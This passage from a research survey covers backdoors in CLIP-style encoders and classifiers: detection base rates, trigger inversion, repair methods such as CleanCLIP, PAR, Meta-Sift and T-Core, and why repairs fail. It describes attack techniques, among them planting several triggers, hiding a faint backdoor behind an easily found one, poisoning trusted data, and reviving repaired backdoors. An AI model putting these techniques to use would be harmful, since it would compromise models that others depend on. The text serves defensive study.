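Suppose it is one in 1,000, and someone tests 100,000 encoders. Of the 100 with a backdoor, DECREE flags 99. Of the 99,900 clean ones it flags 1.8%, or about 1,800. Only 99 of the 1,899 flags are correct, which is about 5%. In general, if p is the share of encoders with a backdoor,

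share of flags that are correct = 0.991·p / (0.991·p + 0.018·(1 − p))

| Encoders with a backdoor | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 3 in 4 (as in the experiment) | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because DECREE wrongly flagged only two of 111 clean encoders. Both were among 30 small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and DECREE flagged none of the 24 clean CLIP encoders. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.2% to 6.4%. If one encoder in 1,000 is compromised, the share of flagged encoders that are actually compromised could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 30%.

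A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of DECREE's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 correct flags and only about 32 of the 1,800 false ones, so 75% of the encoders flagged twice would have a backdoor. But independence is doubtful, because an accidental backdoor could set off both tests. Reese and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to exploit accidental backdoors just like planted ones, so some false alarms may reveal a real weakness.

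How certain the user needs to be that an encoder has a backdoor depends on how hard the encoder is to replace. A 5% chance is reason enough to switch if the user can download an equally good encoder, but a poor reason to scrap one that took months to build.

### Why the recovered trigger may be the wrong one

Trigger inversion recovers the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which is rarely the attacker's own trigger. In one test by Feng and colleagues, the attacker's white square covered 19% of the picture, but the recovered mask covered only 5%. They explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so a fragment is enough to activate the backdoor.

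Detection only needs the recovered pattern to be small, so the pattern need not match the attacker's trigger. A mismatch does matter for repair, because a model trained to ignore the recovered pattern may still respond to the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* gives this mismatch as a reason why such repairs often lower the attack success rate less than expected. Some later methods therefore use a generative model to produce a range of working triggers, many of which look nothing like the original, and train the classifier against all of them.

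An encoder can also contain several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three in one encoder, using a white square in the bottom right corner, a green one in the upper left and a purple one in the centre as triggers. Each trigger had its own target class, and the attack success rates were 99.73%, 99.86% and 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 75.61%, compared with 76.14% for a clean encoder, so accuracy did not reveal the extra backdoors. In another test, three triggers aimed at three different downstream tasks succeeded at least 93% of the time.

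DECREE returns one pattern per encoder. A defender who removes the backdoor behind that pattern has to run the test again to look for other backdoors. An attacker could plant one backdoor with an easily detected patch as its trigger and another with a faint trigger like BadVision's, and the defender might stop looking after removing the first.

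## How are backdoors removed from an encoder, and do they stay removed?

A user who cannot replace a compromised encoder can try to repair its weights. A good repair gives a triggered image roughly the embedding it would have without the trigger, and leaves the embeddings of ordinary images unchanged. Most methods need some clean data, and several also need a recovered trigger or an example of the attack.

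### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to continue CLIP's original training on clean image-caption pairs. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tried this on models they had trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. After ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, the patch backdoor still worked on 99.8% of images, down from 99.94%. As with BadVision, training on data without the trigger did little to change the encoder's response to the trigger.

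Fine-tuning with class labels worked much better. The researchers trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the ASR of all four attacks fell to between 0% and 0.17%. They explain that the encoder loses the link between trigger and target as it adapts to the new task. The learning rate was also ten times higher than in the fine-tuning on clean pairs, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. This repair suits a user who wants a classifier for a fixed set of classes. It trains the image encoder without the text encoder, so the two probably no longer match well enough for zero-shot use.

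### Pruning and distillation

Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method for classifiers, assumes that a backdoor has its own neurons. The user runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that stay almost inactive, and fine-tunes the rest. A neuron that responds only to the patch would be inactive on ordinary photographs, so it would be removed.

This assumption often fails. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10. It cut the ASR of an attack that slightly warps the image from 99.59% to 0.79%, but the ASR of the patch attack stayed at 100%. To find the right neurons to prune, the user would have to measure how much each neuron's activity changes when the trigger is added to an image, which Iwahana and colleagues call the trigger-activated change. The user can't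 calculate this without the trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues found that the substitutes used by pruning methods often pick the wrong neurons.

Neural Attention Distillation (2021) doesn't require guessing which neurons carry the backdoor. The user fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on clean data and uses the copy as a teacher. The user then trains the original on the same data while keeping its attention maps close to the teacher's. These maps show where in the image each layer responds. The method works only if fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher. For CLIP, the 99.8% result suggests that fine-tuning on clean pairs alone would not produce a good teacher.

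MIMIC, a 2024 method for encoders, trains a student encoder to reproduce the features of the suspect encoder, the teacher, on clean images. The student starts from random weights, so it has no backdoor at first. MIMIC uses mutual information, a statistical measure, to identify which of the teacher's layers hold the most useful ordinary knowledge. The teacher's response to the trigger hardly shows up on clean images, so the student has little chance to copy it. But the student has to learn everything else from a small clean dataset, which is probably much harder for a broad encoder like CLIP than for a small one trained on CIFAR-10.

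### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues' own repair, CleanCLIP, keeps the clean pairs and adds a second loss:

L = λ₁·L(CLIP) + λ₂·L(within)

Both weights are normally 1. For the new term, the training program makes an altered copy of every image, for example by distorting it or changing its colours, and of every caption, by changing some of the words. The image half of the term is

L(within, images) = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(τ·s(Iᵢ, Ĩᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ·s(Iᵢ, Ĩⱼ)) ]

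where Ĩᵢ is the altered copy of image Iᵢ and s is their similarity. This is the CLIP loss with altered images in place of captions, as in contrastive learning on images alone. The caption half does the same for text, and the full term is the average of the two.

The backdoor depends on a link between the patch in the image and bananas in the caption. The within-modality loss weakens this link by making the image encoder organise images by what they look like, regardless of their captions. The CLIP loss preserves the ordinary links between images and captions.

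The table gives the ASR, followed by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, for models fine-tuned on the 100,000 clean pairs.

| Attack | No repair | CLIP loss only | Within-modality loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% / 19.1% | 99.8% / 18.5% | 0.9% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 18.1% |
| Blended noise | 99.5% / 18.3% | 99.0% / 17.8% | 0.5% / 11.1% | 9.8% / 18.1% |
| Slight warp | 99.2% / 18.8% | 98.0% / 17.9% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 0.1% / 18.7% |
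| Patch, clean-label | 83.6% / 19.3% | 70.1% / 18.4% | 0.9% / 13.4% | 11.1% / 19.0% |

The within-modality loss alone removes the backdoor but also damages the match between images and captions, which reduces accuracy by about a third. With both losses, accuracy hardly changes, but three of the attacks still succeed on about one in ten triggered images.

CleanCLIP changed the embeddings as intended. In the poisoned model, the embeddings of an image and its copy with the blended trigger had an average similarity of 0.19. CleanCLIP raised this to about 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained on clean data.

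Bansal and colleagues also planted the patch backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP model by fine-tuning it on partly poisoned data. CleanCLIP, this time using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

The source of the clean pairs affected the two triggers differently, so a user who does not know the trigger cannot tell which source to choose. With pairs from COCO instead of CC3M, the patch still succeeded 29.3% of the time and the blended trigger never did. With pairs from another collection, SBU Captions, the patch succeeded 2.5% of the time and the blended trigger 19.7%.

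### Stronger pre-training makes CleanCLIP fail

Some developers add a within-modality loss during pre-training because it improves accuracy. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, tested whether CleanCLIP still works on such models. They trained CLIP on datasets of three million and six million pairs, with the patch attack in 0.05% of the pairs, and the ASR exceeded 99% every time. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, tried many learning rates, and kept the most accurate model whose ASR was 5% or less.

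| Training pairs | Pre-training loss | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | CLIP | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| 3 million | CLIP and within-modality | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 6 million | CLIP | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 million | CLIP and within-modality | 23.9% | 13.1% |

Removing the backdoor from the last model reduced its accuracy by 45%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models with the added loss were trained in batches of 128 pairs and the others in batches of 256, but the same pattern appeared in every variation. When the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, removing it reduced accuracy by 17% with the CLIP loss and 33% with both losses. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the reductions were 30% and 41%.

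CleanCLIP substantially reduced the accuracy of the more capable models, even those trained with only the CLIP loss. Bansal and colleagues reported a much smaller drop for OpenAI's CLIP, but they accepted an ASR of 17%, whereas Verma and colleagues required 5%.

One possible explanation is that CleanCLIP uses the same losses as the stronger pre-training, so the model learns nothing new from it. To test this, Verma and colleagues added a third loss, in which the image encoder had to predict which of 1,000 groups each picture belonged to. The extra loss did not help, even when a far more accurate model supplied the groups. Penalising large weights also failed, as did shrinking the weights and adding noise before fine-tuning. Doubling the clean data, training for 100 epochs or giving the within-modality loss more weight improved the results slightly, but never enough.

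They conclude that the stronger objective plants the backdoor more firmly, but this is more a description of the result than an explanation. The within-modality loss may teach the image encoder to recognise the patch as a visual feature independently of the captions, much as image-only encoders learn a frequency pattern without labels. If so, breaking the link between the patch and the captions would remove only part of the backdoor.

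The stronger objective also makes it hard to know when to stop fine-tuning, because a real user cannot measure the ASR without the trigger. This mattered little for models pre-trained with the CLIP loss, whose ASR fell and stayed low in all three plotted runs. For models pre-trained with the stronger objective, the best model appeared partway through fine-tuning, and continuing could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again.

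CleanCLIP also depends on the clean pairs containing no poison. Verma and colleagues put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000. Models pre-trained with the CLIP loss could then keep their accuracy only if their ASR stayed at 30% to 50%. With the stronger objective, the model trained on six million pairs had to lose about 80% of its accuracy to reach an ASR of 5%, and the ASR of the model trained on three million pairs never fell below 90%.

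Verma and colleagues therefore advise developers to pre-train with the CLIP loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy. In the filtering experiments, however, added losses of this kind removed most of what the filter had missed. Both results can hold because the added losses help after a filter has removed nearly all the poison, but make the model harder to repair if enough poison remains for it to learn the backdoor.

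### Triggers that survive the altered copies

CleanCLIP also works less well against some trigger patterns, a weakness that does not depend on pre-training. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the random noise in the usual patch with thin coloured stripes. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of the noise patch from 99.2% to 14.2%, but reduced the ASR of the striped patch only from 99.8% to 62.3%. Giving the within-modality loss much more weight lowered accuracy and hardly changed the ASR.

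Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP works best when its image alterations resemble the trigger. The usual alterations distort noise but leave stripes recognisable. When the researchers added stripes to the alterations, CleanCLIP removed a blended stripe trigger. But no set of alterations can cover every trigger an attacker might choose, and CleanCLIP still failed against the word "Watermarked" printed faintly across the picture.

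Their own method, PAR, makes no assumption about the trigger. It pushes the encoder's embeddings away from those of the compromised encoder and uses clean pairs to restore ordinary performance:

L = L(CLIP) − ½·(S(images) + S(captions))

Each S is the average of 2 − 2·cos(new embedding, old embedding) over a batch of clean data, and it is included in the loss only while it is at or below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, training would push the new embeddings away from the old ones until their average cosine similarity fell to 0.75. After that, only the CLIP loss would remain. The encoder relearns from the clean pairs that dog pictures belong with dog captions, but it has no data from which to relearn the trigger.

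| Trigger | ASR without repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended word | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Both methods reduced zero-shot accuracy from about 57% to 53%. PAR could also remove the striped-patch backdoor completely, even with computer-generated pictures instead of real ones, which helps a user who has no clean pairs. But the faint-word trigger still worked almost a fifth of the time. PAR is also designed to move the embeddings, so classifiers built on the old encoder probably need retraining, which a repair is partly meant to avoid.

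### Unlearning a recovered trigger

Fine-tuning on clean images stamped with a recovered trigger normally requires correct labels. SSL-Cleanse (2023) adapts this method to encoders and needs no labels. It groups the embeddings of clean images into clusters and looks for a small pattern that, when stamped on other images, moves their embeddings into one of the clusters. It then fine-tunes the encoder until an image gets the same embedding with the pattern as without it.

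Jindal and colleagues tried the labelled version on prompt-tuned CLIP models. They fine-tuned the models on images containing the pattern their detector had recovered, which reduced the real trigger's ASR to below 10%. The recovered pattern was therefore close enough to the real trigger to be useful, but the method requires labelled images for the task.

Iwahana and colleagues do not look for a pattern of pixels at all. They estimate how the trigger moves an image's representation in the layer just before a classifier's output. For every class k, their program finds the shortest shift s that makes the classifier assign all clean images to k:

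minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here x̂ᵢ is the representation of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the classifier's weights for the two classes (the bias terms are left out). The simplified classifier from earlier represents dogs as (1, 0) and bananas as (0, 1) and chooses the class with the larger number. The shortest shift that takes a dog to the edge of the banana class is (−0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 long. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to the other images, so the shift needed to reach it is unusually short. The user then fine-tunes the classifier to label images correctly even after this shift.

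On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 99.7% to 2.4% and accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. The results on traffic signs were similar. Iwahana and colleagues call their method consistently better than earlier ones, but one competitor had a slightly better combined score on CIFAR-10 and another did on traffic signs. The cut-off for an unusually short shift also has to suit the dataset, because the one they used for CIFAR-10 would have flagged a clean classifier on a dataset with 200 classes. The method relies on class weights, which an encoder doesn't have, so it can repair a downstream classifier but not the encoder on its own.

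Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use low-rank adapters to find the target class and to repair the model. An adapter of this kind is a small set of extra weights, which the user trains while the original weights W stay frozen. It changes W by ΔW = B·A, where B and A are narrow matrices with few numbers. Their method has three steps:

1. The user trains a separate adapter towards each class. A backdoored model already has a shortcut to the target class, so the adapter for that class needs only a small change that points in nearly the same direction as the existing weights.
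2. For the class that best fits this description, the program recovers a trigger in much the same way as Neural Cleanse.
3. A new adapter learns to give stamped images their correct labels. If the recovered pattern covers a large part of the image, the user fine-tunes on clean images instead, because the real trigger is probably not a patch.

After repair, the mean ASR was 19.9% but the median was 9.7%, because the repair usually worked well but sometimes failed badly. The highest mean ASRs were 48.5% for a blended trigger on handwritten digits and 46.1% for a patch on CIFAR-100. A user with a single model would not know whether its repair had worked. The figures also exclude models whose target class the method misidentified, so the mean ASR over all models was probably higher.

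A good repair must preserve clean accuracy as well as lower the ASR. In the same tests, Neural Attention Distillation left a lower mean ASR than the adapters, at 12.7%, but its average clean accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 78.2% for the adapters. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 32.6%, with a clean accuracy of 72.6%.

### Patching after one observed failure

Mudjacking (2024) is for a user who learns of the backdoor only when it causes an error. Suppose a system built on the encoder labels a patched dog as a banana and someone notices. The user gives Mudjacking this image and an ordinary picture of a dog as a reference. The method then adjusts the encoder with three aims:

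- The patched dog gets an embedding close to that of the reference dog.
- Clean images keep their embeddings.
- Other images with the same trigger also get correct embeddings. For this, the method estimates which part of the failed image caused the error and pastes it onto clean images.

Unlike trigger inversion, this method starts from the attacker's real trigger, but it can be used only after the attack has succeeded at least once and somebody has recognised the mistake as an attack and kept the image. A trigger spread faintly over the whole image is probably also harder to isolate from a single example than a patch.

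### Repaired models can relearn the backdoor quickly

Researchers usually call a repair successful when the trigger no longer works. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the backdoor was actually gone. They repaired image classifiers with five methods, then fine-tuned each classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. In one CIFAR-10 setting, this test needed fewer than 25 poisoned images, compared with 2,500 in the original attack.

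The backdoor came back whichever method had been used to repair the model. The attack success rate rose by an average of about 82 percentage points for a pruning method and 85 for a fine-tuning method, which were two of the best methods. A classifier that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept part of theirs.

This could happen without an attacker modifying the weights directly. A user who adapts a repaired model to a new task with new web data might accidentally include a few poisoned images.

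Min and colleagues also revived the backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to add a faint disturbance to each triggered image, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. The disturbance imitates the effect of the five epochs of retraining. It raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average, but had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean models. The attacker needs a retrained copy of the repaired model to build the disturbance. When disturbances built for one repair method were used on models repaired by other methods, the average ASR was 32.1%. This figure is more relevant to an attacker who does not know how the user repaired the model.

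For comparison, the researchers repaired some models with the real trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, their average ASR was 1.3% after repair and 2.2% after retraining. A lasting repair is therefore possible, but this one requires the exact trigger. Repairs that used a recovered trigger did not last as well, which confirms that the recovered pattern captures only part of the backdoor.

To see why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

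W(t) = (1 − t)·W(backdoored) + t·W(repaired)

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than about half of the mixture. For repairs that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Ordinary repairs leave the model so close to the backdoored one that a little retraining restores the backdoor.

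Path-Aware Minimization also uses a recovered trigger, but trains the model to resist the backdoor's return. At each step, the program moves a short distance from the current weights towards the backdoored ones. It calculates how the weights at that point should change to classify clean and trigger-stamped images correctly, then applies that change to the current weights. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after the retraining test. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, and the repair lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%.

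### Why a low attack success rate is weak evidence

These experiments used classifiers, but *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) attacks a text encoder that finds documents for an AI search agent. On one set of questions, the agent's answers scored 54.0% normally and 25.6% when the question contained the trigger. A large gap between the two scores remained after fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, and also after removing 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning.

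The researchers also tried to overwrite the attacker's backdoor by planting one of their own, which led every question with their trigger to a single document, and then training the encoder to forget it. In their checks, this document ranked first 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning, yet the attacker's backdoor survived. If they had tested only for their own backdoor, they would have wrongly concluded that the encoder was clean.

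A user who repairs an encoder with a recovered trigger can measure the ASR only on that trigger, which the repair trained the encoder to ignore. In published experiments, researchers know the real trigger and can measure the ASR on it, but a low ASR still does not show whether the backdoor would return after slight retraining or with a slightly different image.

A more demanding test is to retrain a copy of the repaired encoder on a few triggered examples and compare how fast it learns the backdoor with how fast a clean encoder does. The user would have to make the examples with the recovered trigger and find a clean encoder they trust. If they have one, they may do better to use it instead of the repaired encoder.

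### Backdoors in the architecture

All of these repairs change the weights, but an attacker can put the backdoor in the architecture instead. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network designed with an extra path from the input to the later layers. The path disrupts the output when a particular pattern, such as a checkerboard, appears in the input. It works without any learned weights, so it survives fine-tuning and even retraining from scratch on clean data.

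The user has to look for this kind of backdoor in the model's code. If the encoder has a standard design, the simplest protection is to download only the weights and load them into a trusted implementation, which does not contain the extra path.

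## How much trusted data does each defence need?

Testing an encoder for a backdoor takes much less trusted data than repairing it. DECREE needs about 1,000 unlabelled pictures to test an encoder, which a user could take with a phone, while CleanCLIP needs at least 100,000 pictures with matching captions to repair one. Several other defences need no trusted data but rely instead on assumptions about the attack, which an attacker can often violate.

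### What counts as trusted data

Papers on defences use "clean data" for several things that differ greatly in cost:

- Labelled examples, such as images with correct class names or, for CLIP, images with fitting captions. Ten images per class means 100 images for CIFAR-10 but 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
- Unlabelled examples, such as images or captions on their own.
- A clean sample of the original training set, which only someone with access to that set can draw.
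- Data from a similar source, such as photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection.
- A reference model that the defender knows to be clean.

According to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), defences that use clean data typically assume a set equal to 5% of the training data. That is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 but would be 20 million image-text pairs for CLIP. Repairs of CLIP use far less. Bansal and colleagues, for example, used 250,000 pairs to repair OpenAI's model, equal to 0.06% of its training data.

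The origin of the data matters as well as the amount. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, repaired backdoored classifiers with clean images from different sources, keeping the number of images fixed. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch backdoor.

| Source of the 2,500 labelled images | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
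|---|---|---|
| Held out from the original dataset | 88.7% | 1.9% |
| Images with altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated images | 86.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the same size | 76.4% | 1.7% |

Using data from any of the four sources removed the backdoor, but accuracy was 12 points lower with the ImageNet photographs than with the held-out images. Methods that change only a few weights lost less accuracy.

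Images that the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best, but they sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when the researchers fine-tuned a model backdoored with a blended trigger. Wei and colleagues suggest that images the model has not seen push the weights further from their backdoored state. A user therefore has to weigh accuracy against security even when every image is clean.

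Their remedy, Guided Input Calibration, slightly alters each outside image x so that the suspect model f recognises it more easily:

minimise ℓ(f(x + ε), y), with no pixel value changing by more than 0.1

Here y is the correct label and ε is the alteration. The defender then repairs the model with the altered images. With the ImageNet photographs, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 76.4% to 85.1%, and the ASR stayed below 2%. The method needs correct labels, so it does not directly help a defender who has only unlabelled images and an encoder.

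### What each method assumes

| Method | Stage | Trusted data | Amount | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | During training | None | – | The model learns poison before clean data |
| SafeCLIP | During training | None | – | Poison is rare, and its images do not match its captions |
| PGRL | During training | Labelled images | 10 per class | Poisoned images differ from the clean images that share their label |
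| SLOF | Before retraining | None | – | Poisoned pairs have few close neighbours in a random batch |
| DECREE | Finished encoder | Unlabelled images | About 1,000 | The trigger is a small patch |
| AMDET | Finished text encoder | Captions and a clean reference model | Thousands of captions, one model | A planted backdoor is more regular than a natural one |
| CleanCLIP | Repair | Image-caption pairs | 100,000 to 250,000 | Altering the images disrupts the trigger |
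| BackdoorIDS | In use | None | – | Covering the trigger makes the embedding jump |

Some methods need cleaner trusted images than others. DECREE stamps its own pattern on each image, so a few poisoned images among the 1,000 would probably make little difference. CleanCLIP trains on its trusted pairs, so any poisoned ones can reinforce the backdoor.

A defence can also fail if it has too little trusted data. Guo and colleagues tested confusion training, which adds deliberately mislabelled clean images to the training data so that the model fails to learn the ordinary classes. The model still learns the trigger, which makes the poisoned images easy to find. The method worked with 200 clean images per class but failed with ten.

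A method that needs no trusted data depends more heavily on its assumptions. For example, one training method that Guo and colleagues tested assumes that cropping and recolouring damage a trigger more than they damage ordinary features. This is true of patch triggers, but blended and frequency triggers survive both.

Defences that check inputs can also work without trusted data. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in pictures, uses only the current picture and the boxes and scores the model returns for it, so the user needs no training data or example of the trigger.

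In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined the resources required by 183 defences published between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% work during training. Few work before training, and few combine stages. The defences most often require auxiliary models, which are models other than the one being protected. Defenders often have to train these from scratch, which can be too expensive for large models. Among defences that work before training, the second most common requirement is poisoned data. Abad and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because the defender would need examples of every attack that might occur.

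Many of the defences also assume access to clean training data. Abad and colleagues call this unrealistic for models shared on public platforms such as Hugging Face, where users rarely see the training set. They recommend methods that work with new samples from a similar distribution. This is sensible, but the ImageNet results show how much accuracy a model can lose when the samples are not similar enough.

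### What happens if the trusted set contains poison

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a few poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five defences. The frequency detector looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies, and MNTD is a model trained to recognise backdoored models. I-BAU repairs a model by searching for possible triggers and training the model to ignore them, and MW-Net trains models on data with wrong labels.

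| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 in 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 in 1,000 | AUC | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, as a repair | 30 in 1,000 | ASR after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 in 1,000 | ASR after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 20 in 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

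A single poisoned image made the frequency detector perform worse than guessing. I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images than Neural Cleanse because it stamps its recovered trigger on fewer images. Training on these stamped images with their correct labels teaches the model to ignore the trigger, while the poisoned images teach it to respond to the trigger. Because I-BAU stamps fewer images, it takes less poison to outweigh them.

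These results imply that a defender needs clean data to find the poison, but cannot tell which data is clean without finding the poison first.

Having people check the images does not guarantee a clean trusted set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The checkers missed about 8% of the images with only a false label, 11% of those with both a false label and an altered picture, and more than 86% of those with an altered picture and a correct label. Random guessing would have missed about 90%. The checkers also rejected 9% of the clean images.

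Even the better of these results leaves too much poison. About 11 of 100 patched images with false labels would remain, along with about 818 of 900 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall from 10% to 1.3%, still above the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. People might do better with full-size photographs, however, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

Simple automatic filters were sometimes worse than picking images at random. One used ABL's rule, keeping the images with the highest loss early in training. When the attacker assigned labels at random, this filter selected 4.5 times as much poison as random picking, because mislabelled images have a high loss. Another filter reconstructed a typical image of each class from the trained model and kept the images closest to it. Against one clean-label backdoor, all 100 images it selected from the target class were poisoned, although the attacker had poisoned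 only a tenth of that class. The model had probably learned the trigger as the most typical feature of the class.

### Meta-Sift: finding a small clean subset

A defender can build a trusted set without finding all the poison, because a few hundred clean images are often enough and the defender can leave out any doubtful ones. Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift to find a clean subset in a labelled dataset.

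Meta-Sift relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data. If it has seen only real bananas with the label "banana", it will recognise a patched dog as a dog, so the loss for the false label is high. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a training part B of the dataset that makes the loss on the remaining examples as high as possible:

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ_B, z) over all examples z outside B

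Here θ_B is the weights of a model trained on B, and L is its loss on an example. B must include equally many examples from each class and at least half of the dataset. It must be this large because a model trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data. The method therefore assumes that poison is a minority in every class.

Trying every possible division would take far too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 (left out of B) and 1 (included in B):

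1. It trains an image classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch, with every example counting fully.
2. A small second network, with 100 nodes, turns each example's loss into a weight.
3. For each batch of images, the program makes a trial update of the classifier with these weights. It then adjusts the small network so that the examples with low weights have a high loss under the trial classifier.
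4. It discards the trial update and updates the classifier with the new weights. One pass through the data is enough.
5. It repeats the training with different random seeds, which gives several pairs of classifier and weighting network.
6. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs every image, and each pair assigns weights to the altered copies. The program averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class.

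The last step helps because a model's prediction for a clean image usually stays the same when the image is altered slightly. An image that gets a high weight only some of the time is more suspicious.

In all 12 attack set-ups on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It used five training runs of about 100 seconds each, while three of the five simple filters first needed a full classifier that took 90 minutes to train. In a test on traffic signs, I-BAU reduced a patch attack's success rate to 10.7% with 1,000 images selected by Meta-Sift, compared with 12.6% with an ordinary clean set and 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

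Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model from scratch. Zeng and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks that added faint noise to the poisoned images to make them look clean. Neither got a poisoned image into the selected 1,000. An attacker could violate the method's main assumption by controlling most of a class, but this is much harder. Meta-Sift also needs class labels, so a developer cannot apply it unchanged to CLIP's captions.

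### When both the encoder and the data are suspect

When someone downloads an encoder and uses it to train a classifier on images from the web, both the encoder and the images may be poisoned. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a user in this position who has no other data and only enough computing power to train a small part of the network.

Several existing defences did badly in tests. Confusion training and ASSET each had 1,000 clean images to help them search a CIFAR-10 dataset poisoned with patched images. ASSET found 32% of the poisoned images and confusion training found none. Poisoned and clean images were much harder to tell apart when the encoder was fixed and only the last layers were trained. ABL needs no clean data, but in a test on traffic signs, all 392 images it isolated as suspicious were clean. Meta-Sift sometimes selected poisoned images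 as clean, even when the triggers were simple.

The framework that Zhang and colleagues propose, T-Core, starts with a few images that are very probably clean and gradually adds more:

1. The user trains a classifier on all the data. For each class, the program groups the images by their representations in several layers of the network and keeps only images that belong to the largest group in every layer. Among these, it prefers images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. The best 1% of each class become the "seed".
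2. The program expands the seed by confusion training. It trains the classifier on the untrusted images with their given labels and on the seed images with random wrong labels. This disrupts what the classifier knows about ordinary images, so those with the highest loss are almost all clean. The program adds them to the seed and repeats the step until it has 10 to 20% of the data.
3. The program looks for the parts of the encoder that are useful for clean images. It first damages the classifier's performance by changing less than 1% of the encoder's weights. It then uses the trusted images to learn which channels, or groups of weights, best restore the performance. About 90% of the channels count as trusted, and the program resets the others to random values.
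4. The user trains the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted images. The program gradually adds images that the new classifier fits well, and stops at 90% of the dataset.

The attacker poisoned between 10% and 30% of the target class in 225 tests, and the seed was free of poison in 212 of them. The full method kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% whether the poison was in the encoder, in the dataset or in both with the same trigger. In one test with BadEncoder and traffic signs, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 3.9%, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 90.9% because the user also retrained part of the encoder. With only 5,000 training images of animals and vehicles, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2%.

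Stopping at 90% is important. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, stopping there gave a final training set with 13 poisoned images and an ASR of 5.9%, while continuing to 95% gave one with 88 poisoned images and an ASR of 79.4%. A real user has to choose the stopping point without knowing how many poisoned images there are.

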